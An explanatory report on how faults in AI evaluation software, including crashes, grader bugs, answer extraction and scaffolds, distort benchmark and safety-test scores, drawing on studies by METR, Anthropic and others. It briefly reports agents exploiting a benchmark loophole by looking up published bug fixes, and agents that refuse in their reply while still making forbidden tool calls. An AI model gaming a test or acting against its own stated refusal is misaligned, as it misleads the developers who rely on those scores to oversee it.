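# Relying on AI evaluation tools without independent checks

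## What an evaluation harness does, and how its errors enter a score

In an AI evaluation, a person or a program gives an AI system a task and scores its response. Companies that develop large language models rely on these tests to learn what a new model can do, from answering science questions to breaking into computers, and how it behaves when a user asks for something harmful. Most of this work is automated, with software presenting the tasks, collecting and grading the output, and reporting a percentage. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, deployment and safety decisions depend on accurate measurement, and flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

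What a developer knows about its own model depends partly on whether the testing software works. If the software stops with an error message, an engineer can see that something needs repair. An error is harder to catch when the software still reports a believable number, because nobody has much reason to look for it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for what counts as success. An *evaluation harness* is the software that presents those tasks to a model, collects its output, has it graded and reports the score. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, a study of 57 harnesses, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how". The difference is roughly that between an exam paper and the process of sitting and marking the exam. A score is unreliable if either the harness is faulty or the benchmark's answer key is wrong, even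 when the other is sound. The two overlap somewhat in practice, since grading code often ships with the benchmark and runs inside the harness.

### One task, from loading to reported score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks for AI agents, which are models with access to tools. The agents work by typing commands into a computer. In one task, query-optimize, the agent has to improve a database query. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), every such task contains a written instruction, a ready-made software environment, a reference solution known to be correct, test code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors.

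The harness begins by loading the task and building its environment. Some tasks rely on software packages or websites that change after the benchmark's release, which can make even the reference solution fail. Buchanan and colleagues found this kind of drift in 12 of the 89 tasks. A model that attempts a drifted task gets the same zero it would get if it weren't capable of solving the task.

The next step is to build the prompt, which contains the instruction, a description of the available tools and, as the run goes on, a record of what the agent has done so far. The *scaffold*, the part of the setup that lets a model act over many steps (prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules), does most of this. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves models to applications, describes a timing bug that silently drops earlier turns of a conversation from the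 text the model receives. The model then responds correctly to an incomplete history. That bug was in serving software, but a harness that assembles a long conversation piece by piece could lose turns in the same way, and the model would then appear forgetful.

The harness then sends the prompt to the model, usually through a company's servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared several hosts of the same open models and found that one, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct setting for how much reasoning GPT-OSS should do. The model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. An evaluator who had tested only the highest level would have seen an ordinary-looking score and had no hint of the problem.

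When the agent issues a command, the harness runs it inside a container, an isolated environment with its own memory allowance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench setup killed any container as soon as it exceeded its allowance, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. Anthropic noticed the problem because its scores did not match the public leaderboard and because as many as 6% of tasks were failing from infrastructure errors.

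After the run, the harness has to find the answer. For a multiple-choice test, it typically applies a pattern-matching rule to the model's text, and it marks a correct answer wrong if the rule's author did not foresee the format. An agent's answer is more often a file or a changed database, and the harness has to check the right place. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench. If a task calls for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests check only one particular path, an agent that saves a correct script elsewhere fails.

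Then the *grader*, which may be code, a person or another AI model, decides whether the output passes. The test code for query-optimize required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction did not mention this, so an agent could improve the query and still fail because it had changed the file. Mismatches like this can hide a lot of competence. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the benchmark, the pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to above 50%, mostly because the tests now accepted valid solutions.

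Some runs end before they can be graded because of an *infrastructure failure*, such as a crash or a lost connection caused by the test setup rather than the model. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts end this way and 45 of the other 90 pass. The score is 50% if the harness drops those 10 runs and 45% if it counts them as failures. Reputable work uses both rules. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, leaves unscored runs out of one analysis and counts them as unsuccessful in another, and states which rule applies to each. A harness can also retry the run, but an agent can cause a crash itself, and a retry would then give it a second attempt. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, therefore retries only failures that occur before the agent starts work and grades everything after that point. The problem arises when a harness applies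 a default that nobody chose and its users do not know which rule it is.

A harness can introduce errors even in a step as simple as averaging. If an agent succeeds on 75% of single attempts and gets three attempts at each task, it will succeed on all three about 42% of the time and at least once about 98% of the time. All three percentages are valid, but they measure different things. If a harness reports one under another's label, nobody could recognise the error from the number alone.

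Finally, some evaluators fit a statistical model to the results. NIST, the US standards institute, tried this in its report AI 800-3 with 22 language models and three benchmarks, using a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's accuracy. This kind of analysis starts from the recorded passes and failures, so if a task is broken and every model fails it, the regression will estimate a high difficulty for it and the output will look normal.

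Extreme results tend to attract attention. Anthropic advises that a 0% pass rate over many attempts at an agent test most often means the task is broken, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also treats such a rate as a red flag. There is no similar rule of thumb for spotting a fault that lowers a score from 55% to 48%.

### The arithmetic of two kinds of error

Whatever its origin, a fault that changes a verdict can do so in only two ways. It can record a success as a failure, a *false fail*, or a failure as a success, a *false pass*. Let p be the true pass rate, the share of attempts that would pass if every step worked as intended. Let a be the share of those successes that the harness records as failures, and b the share of the true failures that it records as successes. Then

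observed pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The first term is the successes that survive, and the second is the failures that slip through.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and has decided to apply stricter safeguards if it scores 50% or more. (A single cut-off is a simplification of how release decisions work.) The model's true success rate is 55%, so the developer should apply them. But 12% of the runs that would have succeeded crash, and the harness counts them as failures. With a = 0.12 and b = 0, the observed rate is 0.55 × 0.88, or 48.4%, so the developer does not apply the stricter safeguards.

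Suppose the grader also has a loophole that passes 5% of the failed attempts. This adds 0.45 × 0.05, a little over two points, and raises the observed rate to 50.7%. The alarm correctly goes off, and the score looks reasonable although it contains two faults that partly cancel. Fixing only one of them can make the score less accurate. If an engineer finds and closes the loophole, the score drops back to 48.4%, further from the truth, and the alarm no longer goes off.

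Only crashes in runs that would otherwise have succeeded count towards a, so a can be much lower than the crash rate. When Anthropic relaxed its memory limits to three times the specified amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. With no limits at all, the score rose by 6 points, but by then the extra memory was letting the agent try approaches that the original limits ruled out, so the test itself had changed. The 12% in the example is therefore a fairly serious fault, since a harness could crash in far more than 12% of runs without reaching it.

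False passes can be common too. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and a model for it, found that agents on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro often looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the code's revision history and restricted internet access, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help from the web, and this is a vendor's own study, but the result suggests that a b of 5% is plausible.

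The formula also shows that false fails matter more for a strong model, because most of its results are successes that can be misgraded, while false passes matter more for a weak model, because most of its results are failures. At a true success rate of 5%, the same a and b give an observed rate of about 9%, nearly double the true rate.

Comparing models is harder because a and b in the formula can differ between them. On one Terminal-Bench task, Anthropic saw some models start by installing a large set of statistics libraries, which exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limits. The same memory limit therefore produces a different value of a for each approach. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a similar case from an Anthropic engineer. A newer model seemed to have improved, but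 it had avoided a defect in the harness only because it tended to limit the size of its database queries, and much of the gain disappeared once the defect was fixed. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible.

### Why more runs leave the error in place

Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, and agents vary more because one different early step can change the rest of a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. This variation is random noise, which raises the score as often as it lowers it. Averaging over more runs reduces it.

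Systematic error shifts a score in one direction, and averaging does not reduce it. A fault that occurs at random can still have a systematic effect. For example, nobody can predict which runs will lose their connection, but if the harness counts those runs as failures, lost connections can only lower the score.

The example with the crashes makes this concrete. The true rate is 55%, the harness loses 12% of successes, and the score therefore settles around 48.4%. Assuming independent attempts, the usual binomial formula gives:

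| Attempts | 95% range of the score | Chance of reaching the 50% alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.6% to 58.2% | about 41% |
| 1,000 | 45.3% to 51.5% | about 16% |
| 10,000 | 47.4% to 49.4% | below 0.1% |

With 100 attempts, the developer has a fair chance of getting an alarm through random variation. Increasing the number to 10,000 leaves almost no chance of an alarm and narrows the error bar until it excludes the true value, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

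An error bar computed from the runs covers only the variation between runs. Anthropic notes that the effect of its memory limits comes on top of the usual confidence interval. Adding more benchmarks does not obviously help either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the effects of harnesses "do not have zero mean", so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out across tests. This is a position paper, and harnesses built by different people may well have some errors that offset each other. But ten benchmarks run through one harness that miscounts crashes will all be off in the same direction.

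### Which direction reassures

Whether an error is dangerous depends on what a pass means. In a dangerous-capability test, a pass means that the model did something its developer doesn't want it to be able to do, such as carry out a cyberattack, so a false fail makes the model look safer than it is. In a safety test, a pass means that the model behaved well, for example by refusing a harmful request, so the dangerous error is a false pass. The opposite errors also cause problems, such as needless delays and safeguards that get in the way of ordinary users, but they at least prompt somebody to investigate.

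Most of the harness faults described above lower a capability score: the drifted task, the missing reasoning setting, the killed container and the unstated file path. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that evaluators may similarly underestimate abilities that a model has but does not show under default settings.

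The same faults can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a safety test might count how often a model produces harmful instructions, using a grader that searches each reply for harmful content. Epoch AI found that some hosts return empty replies, which this grader would wrongly count as passes because they contain nothing harmful. A capability test would wrongly count the same replies as failures, which also makes the model look safer by understating what it can do.

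### What makes a check independent

Solving the formula for p gives the corrected score, p = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b). The values of a and b have to come from outside the harness, because a harness that could detect its wrong verdicts would not have issued them.

An *independent check* does not share the code, data, grader or interests of what it checks. Running the harness again is not an independent check, because it shares all of these. Running the reference solution is better and catches drifted tasks, but the person who wrote the tests may also have written the solution, which will then tend to satisfy requirements that the instruction never states. That would be a *shared error*, a mistake that two checks both make because of a common cause. The definition includes interests because people choose which results to investigate, and a team that hopes for a low score has less reason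 to question one.

Zhao and colleagues use terms from software testing to explain that, without an independent reference, the harness's own output becomes the standard of truth. They describe a widely used harness that gave a model nearly perfect marks across a whole group of document-summarising tasks because of a bug in the scoring formula. A user discovered the bug by comparing the marks with published results.

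Even a small check can reveal wrong verdicts. The international network recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. In the example with both faults, about 13% of the recorded failures are really successes and about 4% of the recorded passes are really failures. Someone who read the transcripts (the full records) of 50 failures and 50 passes would expect to find about seven wrong verdicts among the failures and two among the passes. That would reveal more than 10,000 further runs would. The reader has to be able to recognise a valid solution that the grader rejected. The harness also produces the transcripts, so even a careful reader could miss a fault if the harness kept no record of what went missing.

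## Surveys of evaluation software and its known faults

Many evaluation harnesses are open source, so anyone can read their code and their users' complaints. Two studies from May 2026 use this material. One sorts thousands of user reports, which shows the faults that people notice. The other examines source code to find out what the software does when a run fails, which most users never see.

### What users report

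Zhao and colleagues gathered 19,638 GitHub issues from the 57 harnesses in their study. An issue is a public post in which someone reports a bug, requests a feature or asks for help. The researchers excluded posts unrelated to running an evaluation and labelled the remaining 16,560 by the stage where the problem arose and by its main cause.

The largest share of problems, 41.4%, arose at the "specification" stage, when the harness loads the model, the test questions and any model grader. Many were mundane, such as a failed login or a dataset that is no longer available. Across all stages, the most common causes were missing features (24.3%), gaps in the documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on data (17.2%).

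Scoring errors, where the code runs but gives a wrong result because of a flaw in how it scores or averages, were much rarer. They made up 8.3% of the issues, or about 1,370 posts. But they were the most common cause of issues at the assessment stage, where the harness turns outputs into scores, accounting for 25.9%.

The 8.3% figure offers limited reassurance because an issue tracker contains only the faults that somebody noticed. Users notice a failed login at once, but they may never report a wrong score that looks plausible. The figures also count posts without weighing their seriousness, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so ten complaints about an unclear manual count for more than one report of a broken formula. However, several posts can describe the same bug, so there may have been fewer than 1,370 separate scoring faults.

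Some of the faults that users caught had produced ordinary-looking numbers. A library from the company Hugging Face included a measure of how well a model outlines objects in an image. The formula left out any area that the model had marked by mistake, so a model could have got a perfect score for finding a cat by labelling the whole image as cat. Someone found the error by comparing the results with another implementation. COMET, a tool that scores translations, let users choose a mathematical function but, for two of its models, used a different one without warning.

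Scoring errors made up a larger share of complaints about harnesses that test a single capability, such as writing correct code or resisting attacks, than about the other three types of harness. (The paper's text gives this share as 11.9% and its chart as 16.8%, but it is the highest of the four in both.) Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because specialised scoring code has fewer other implementations to check against. If so, this matters for safety testing, since a new test for a new danger will often have only one implementation.

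Few harnesses do much to help users spot a bad score. Only 13 of the 57 (22.8%) can report a result's uncertainty, and only five (8.8%) can alert the user when a score gets worse between runs. Error bars would not have revealed the faults just described, because those would recur in every run. An alert might reveal a fault introduced by a software update, but not one present from the start.

An AI model assigned most of the labels. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, labelled the rest. The model matched the agreed human labels 94.2% of the time on the stage of the problem and 89.3% of the time on its cause. The researchers had refined the model's instructions until it agreed well with those human labels, so it may do somewhat worse on new posts. People also find the cause hard to judge, and the two researchers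 initially agreed on only 78% of cases. The model's cause label differed from the human consensus in roughly one case in ten, so a category as small as 8.3% could be noticeably larger or smaller than it appears. The broader finding that setup problems and missing features dominate is more reliable.

### Answer positions fixed in the code

One of the study's examples, involving the social bias test *BBQ*, shows how a harness can work correctly on one dataset and fail on another. Parrish, Chen and colleagues wrote *BBQ*'s sets of questions about people from different social groups, and some questions give too little information to answer. The correct response to those is that the answer can't be determined. A model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

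In the copy of the data that the research institute Ai2 distributes, the option that means "unknown" varies in both wording and position. In one item, two college applicants have the same grades, test scores and activities, and the question is which one the college rejected. The options are, in order, "Can't be determined", Mark Obrien and Roosevelt Mosley. In another item, the question is which of two people is trustworthy with children, and the options are Margaret, Kenneth and "Not known".

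The harness has to identify which option means "unknown". According to Zhao and colleagues, the BBQ code in lm-evaluation-harness (the same widely used harness that had the faulty document-summarising scores) treated any answer in a fixed range of positions in the answer list as "unknown". That range is consistent with the layout of the dataset the code was written for. On a dataset with a different distribution of answers, the code misclassified more than 8,000 answers and gave no error message.

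In a simplified version of the fault, the code always treats the last of three options as "unknown". If a model guesses "Roosevelt Mosley", the last option on the college question, the harness records that it declined to guess and wrongly passes it. If a model correctly answers "Can't be determined", the harness records that it named a person and wrongly fails it.

Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the 8,000 errors made models look more biased or less. Either was possible, depending on how often the models guessed and the order of the answer options. The harness would not have alerted a developer who used this score as evidence that a model treats people fairly, but reading a few dozen questions alongside their recorded verdicts would probably have revealed the fault.

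### What the code does with failed runs

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) began with code rather than complaints. They chose 50 public repositories that compute a score or ranking that a research paper might cite, and selected one version of each in April 2026. They then read the code to see how it handles failures, such as a run that crashes, a model that returns nothing, or a model grader that replies in a form the software cannot read.

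None of the 50 reports how many runs failed or were skipped beside its headline score. In the researchers' classification, 11 absorb failures into the score, 31 drop them with no visible count, and 9 log them somewhere but do not show them next to the score. (These add up to 51 because the researchers classified two parts of simple-evals, a set of tests from OpenAI, separately.)

The categories are fairly loose. Aider, a coding assistant with its own benchmark, is listed among the 31 that drop failures, but its code counts a crashed run as an ordinary failure. VisualWebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, is listed among the 11 that absorb failures, although it removes the affected tasks from its output. The more solid finding is that someone who sees only the score cannot tell how many runs went wrong.

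Harnesses differ, for example, in how they handle a grader's reply that the software cannot read. FastChat, the code behind the chatbot test MT-Bench, leaves the answer out of the average. OpenAI's Evals can give the answer the lowest available score, and the testing tool promptfoo marks it as a failure. On the factual test SimpleQA, simple-evals records that the model did not attempt the question, which excludes the answer from the reported accuracy because that figure covers only attempted questions. Any of these rules might be acceptable if users knew about it. But if the grader gives unreadable replies more often for one model than for another, FastChat could rank the two in the wrong order, and its headline results do not show how many answers were left out.

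Evaluation tools also differ in how they handle crashes. SWE-bench measures how well agents fix bugs in real software, and its official harness counts a task as a failure when a test times out. SWE-agent, a popular scaffold for the same benchmark, deletes runs from the file it submits for grading if they crashed or went over budget. Agents tend to go over budget on difficult tasks, so deleting those runs could make an agent look better than it is.

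Inspect, the harness from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), came closest to being a good example. By default, it treats an error in a single sample as something the user must deal with. A commonly used option lets the evaluation continue despite such errors, presumably so that one crash does not end a long run, but Inspect then provides no count of failures by type.

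This audit can find problems that nobody has noticed, which a survey of complaints cannot. Masters and colleagues tie each claim to specific lines in a specific version of the code, so other people can check it, and the projects' maintainers have acknowledged seven of the bugs. The researchers say that they picked the repositories for relevance and that their results do not estimate how common these practices are overall. Fifteen of the 50 repositories are frameworks for training models, where a mishandled failure may distort what the model learns as well as the reported results. Masters and colleagues also promote a remedy, a format for publishing complete run records, which gives them some interest in finding a problem.

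Reading code also cannot show how often runs fail. If only one run in a thousand crashes, it hardly matters how the harness handles it. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench setup, 6% of tasks failed from infrastructure errors, which suggests that the rate is sometimes high enough to matter, but that is one company and one benchmark. Neither study covers the companies' internal evaluation code, because it is not public. That code could be better than the public code, since these companies can pay engineers to maintain it, or worse, since far fewer people see it.

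### The same outputs under different rules

Masters and colleagues use the term *reporting rule* for the whole procedure that turns recorded runs into a score, including which runs to count, how to grade them and how to average the results. They list 37 discrepancies between such rules. Of these, 22 concern success rates, nine concern costs or counts of tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and six concern timing.

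In the best-known case, from 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with the original evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8 with lm-evaluation-harness. The two programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently. The gap was 12.6 points for the smaller LLaMA-30B and 10.5 for Falcon-40B, so adding the same number to every score would not have corrected the difference. Hugging Face publicly explained the discrepancy at the time. The case is still useful, though the models are long obsolete, because both programs were in serious use and each gave a believable score.

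The total of 37 discrepancies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers classified only five of them as involving two treatments of the same output, and four of those five are about tokens or costs. The fifth is a gap of 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified between two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, both running GPT-4o. But two scaffolds will produce different bug fixes, so much of that gap may be a real difference in performance. The largest discrepancy, up to 24.6 points, comes from rewording the prompt, which can change the model's answers as well as how the software scores them.

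The re-grading experiments are more convincing. In them, Masters and colleagues rescored outputs that other researchers had published, using different rules and without running any model.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (science questions) | Code for running programs or extracting answers | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Whether a missing fix counts as a failure | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
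| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | Simple matching rules or a model grader | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (agents that use tools to help customers) | Grading the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Where to set the pass mark | 20.9 points |

The biggest effect, on MLE-Bench, is the least worrying because it comes from applying two different standards. The same competition entries had a pass rate of 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. A reader would be misled only if a report gave the percentage without saying which standard it used.

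The result on τ-bench is harder to dismiss. Changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents in this benchmark call tools that change a database. One kind of grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and another checks whether the agent made the expected calls. Both appear to measure whether the agent did its job, but an agent that reaches the right state by an unexpected route could pass the first and fail the second. Somebody choosing between the two models on this evidence could have picked either one, depending on a setting in the software.

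The original conclusion held on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent had submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless had submitted nothing for 4. Excluding these reduced Agentless's lead from 15.6 points to 13.3, which still left it clearly ahead.

Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as evaluations become more complex. This is plausible, since grading an agent's run involves many more choices about what to count than grading a multiple-choice answer. But they could re-grade only benchmarks with suitable public records, and six benchmarks with quite different kinds of rule change are too few to establish a trend.

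Saved records can also show what a test fails to measure. In the published results of GAP, a safety benchmark for agents with tools, graders had judged 4,855 written replies to be safe. In 1,002 of those cases (20.6%), the agent had still made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those 1,002 it had visibly refused the request in its reply. A harness that graded only the text would have passed all of them. The GAP paper's subtitle, "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety", suggests that the GAP team already knew about the pattern, so the finding is less new than Masters and colleagues make it sound. It is still a good example of false passes that wrongly reassure a developer.

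Neither study measures how often faults in evaluation software have led to wrong conclusions. To find out, researchers would need to correct the faults behind a representative set of published claims and see which claims still held. The re-grading experiments do something like this for a few cases, with mixed results. The two studies are also not fully independent, because at least seven harnesses appear in both, including Inspect, promptfoo and lm-evaluation-harness.

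### A mismatch between two programs

Surveys of popular public projects also leave out the harnesses that small teams write for their own experiments. In *Position*, a paper arguing that evaluation scores should carry expiry dates, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a harness they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. It had about 3,700 lines of code. The engineering was reasonably careful, since the harness ran its experiments in isolated containers and sorted errors into defined categories.

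One part of the harness was written in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part masked the verdict that the other had computed, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. If, for example, 20 of 100 runs ended with a failed script and 44 of the other 80 succeeded, the true success rate would be 44%, but the harness would report 64%.

The bug got past unit tests, integration tests, and inspection of the output. Gilda and Gilda found it only by searching through the database. They do not explain why the tests missed it, but whoever wrote the tests probably misunderstood the default value in the same way as whoever wrote the code, which would make this a shared error. They also do not say how many results it affected, and they acknowledge that their evidence comes from a single system.

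The harness's output format went through 13 revisions in five weeks, each because a later analysis needed information that the harness had not been recording. Unless every file states its format version, a script can silently compare old and new results that mean different things.

The team also had a false alarm. Scores kept levelling off at 90.5% of the best known result, which looked like a fault in the harness. The scores stopped there because the AI model under test kept choosing the same component for representing text as numbers, and that component could not do any better.

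## The same models scored with different evaluation software

Researchers can measure the influence of evaluation software more directly by giving the same model the same tasks in two harnesses and comparing the scores. Masters and colleagues did something similar when they regraded saved outputs, but regrading tests only the last steps of an evaluation. Running the model again also tests the effects of the prompt, the tools and the resource limits, although it costs more and adds random variation between runs.

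Scoring the same models with different evaluation software shows how much a score depends on the software, but not which score is right. If one harness gives 55% and another 48%, either could be closer to the true success rate, and both could be wrong. Agreement between two harnesses is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both may run the benchmark's own grading code and share its errors.

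Two harnesses may give the same model different scores for several reasons. One harness may have a bug, or the two may reflect different but legitimate choices, such as allowing an agent one hour or two for a task. One may also be better at *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by giving it tools it already knows how to use. Elicitation matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a criminal could find the better setup too. Readers can't identify the cause from the scores alone. Even a higher score doesn't prove better elicitation, because agents can also score higher by exploiting a loophole, as Cursor found when agents looked up published bug fixes.

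### METR's change of harness

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, made one of the most careful comparisons. Its main measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it published new estimates after expanding its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and, at the same time, switching from Vivaria, a harness it built in 2023, to Inspect, the UK institute's harness. Some estimates changed a lot. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

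To find out how much the software contributed, METR compared five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. (It later corrected a statistical mistake in its time-horizon estimates, so these are not its current figures.)

| Model | Vivaria, minutes (confidence interval) | Inspect, minutes (confidence interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) | +5% |
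| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

The changes go in both directions, so neither harness generally gives higher scores. The intervals overlap heavily, but this is limited evidence that the harnesses agree, because the intervals mostly reflect how much an estimate might change with a different set of tasks, and here the tasks were the same. METR therefore also ran paired tests, which compare a model's two scores task by task so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference.

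Sonnet 4.5 is among those three even though its time horizon rose by a third. This is probably because the old collection had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so different outcomes on a few long tasks can change a strong model's time horizon a lot without changing its average score much.

METR thinks the gap arose because Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, elicited slightly better work from GPT-4o and o3, but it does not know what made the difference. METR also compared the two harnesses task by task. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. With five models per task, this test would detect only a large effect.

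On the new tasks, the gaps nearly disappeared. Three models ran in both harnesses. GPT-4o's time horizon was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 minutes under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. The earlier gap for o3 may have come from tasks that METR had since removed or repaired, or partly from luck.

METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise explain most of the change in its estimates, and the software relatively little. The figures for o3 support this. Its time horizon rose by 27 minutes between the two published versions, but changing only the harness lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Another early version of GPT-4 is an even clearer case, because its old and new estimates both came from Vivaria and its time horizon still fell by 35%. METR kept using Vivaria for that model because it was due to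 be retired. GPT-5 had the largest rise but was not in either comparison, so the evidence about its change is indirect.

This is the best evidence that changing harnesses can make little difference. But the team had built one of the harnesses and investigated results that looked odd, and a less careful switch could easily go worse. The comparison also could not detect faults in the tasks. METR revised or removed some tasks because their scoring functions had errors, and a faulty scoring function would presumably have produced the same wrong score in both harnesses.

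### METR's scaffolds and the commercial ones

A harness without bugs can still understate a model's ability if its scaffold is too basic. Some readers suspected that this affected METR's results, because METR used its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. In February 2026, METR reported a test of this, with all runs in Inspect.

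The simpler of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model generates advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code using Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex using GPT-5.

Neither commercial agent did significantly better. The analysis recalculated the time horizons on repeated random samples of the results. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost an even split, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%. This may be because companies design these products for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

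The commercial agents had some disadvantages in the test. METR had to write extra code to run them and describes that code as rough, and OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might have suited Codex better than GPT-5 did. METR also worried that Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling the limit to 32 million barely changed the result.

In the same test, METR read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial agents had done much worse than its own scaffolds. It found a bug in the scoring code, which had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR checked only the commercial agents' poor results, so rescoring those runs could only raise the agents' scores, but they still did not outperform its scaffolds.

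The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. In the January estimates, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a fairly large gap could go unnoticed. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, and that scaffolds matter more for weaker models.

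Both findings can be true. Epoch AI's figures are maximums on a different benchmark, whereas METR compared strong scaffolds with each other. METR had also partly matched its own scaffolds to the models, because preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. The results suggest that an evaluator with a good scaffold may gain little from a more elaborate one, but they don't show that every scaffold is good enough.

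### Scaffolds and answer extraction in safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports larger effects on safety benchmarks. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, including *BBQ* and a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers.

On average, two of the scaffolds made little difference. One was a version of ReAct, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent. The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points.

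Map-reduce has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate call, and then combine the answers. Gringras traced a sample of these calls and found that almost none of those answering the smaller questions contained the multiple-choice options. He then put the options back for 200 questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Llama 4 gave 158 when asked directly and 143 under map-reduce, whether or not the options were restored.

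Whether the missing options count as a bug depends on the purpose of the test. A developer measuring Opus 4.6's bias would want them restored, because the scaffold changes the question by omitting them. A company that sells a product built this way has a real problem, because its customers' questions would lose information too.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, but the average across models rose by only 0.4 points.

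Small choices in how the software reads an answer can change scores by a similar amount. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one, so taking the last valid letter in its reply instead of the first raised its accuracy on *BBQ* from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3%, but the two formats need different graders, so Gringras can't say how much of that rise comes from the models' behaviour. Both formats are legitimate, but a score from one doesn't predict a score from the other.

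In a side test on factual questions, Gringras compared ready-made agent frameworks, and CrewAI scored 48 points higher than OpenAI's Agents SDK. The gap came from a bug in the scoring code, which looked for a capital letter standing on its own, such as A or B. Models in CrewAI tended to reply with just the letter, while in OpenAI's framework their replies averaged 765 characters and often began with something like "I can determine that". The code took the word "I" as the answer and marked it wrong.

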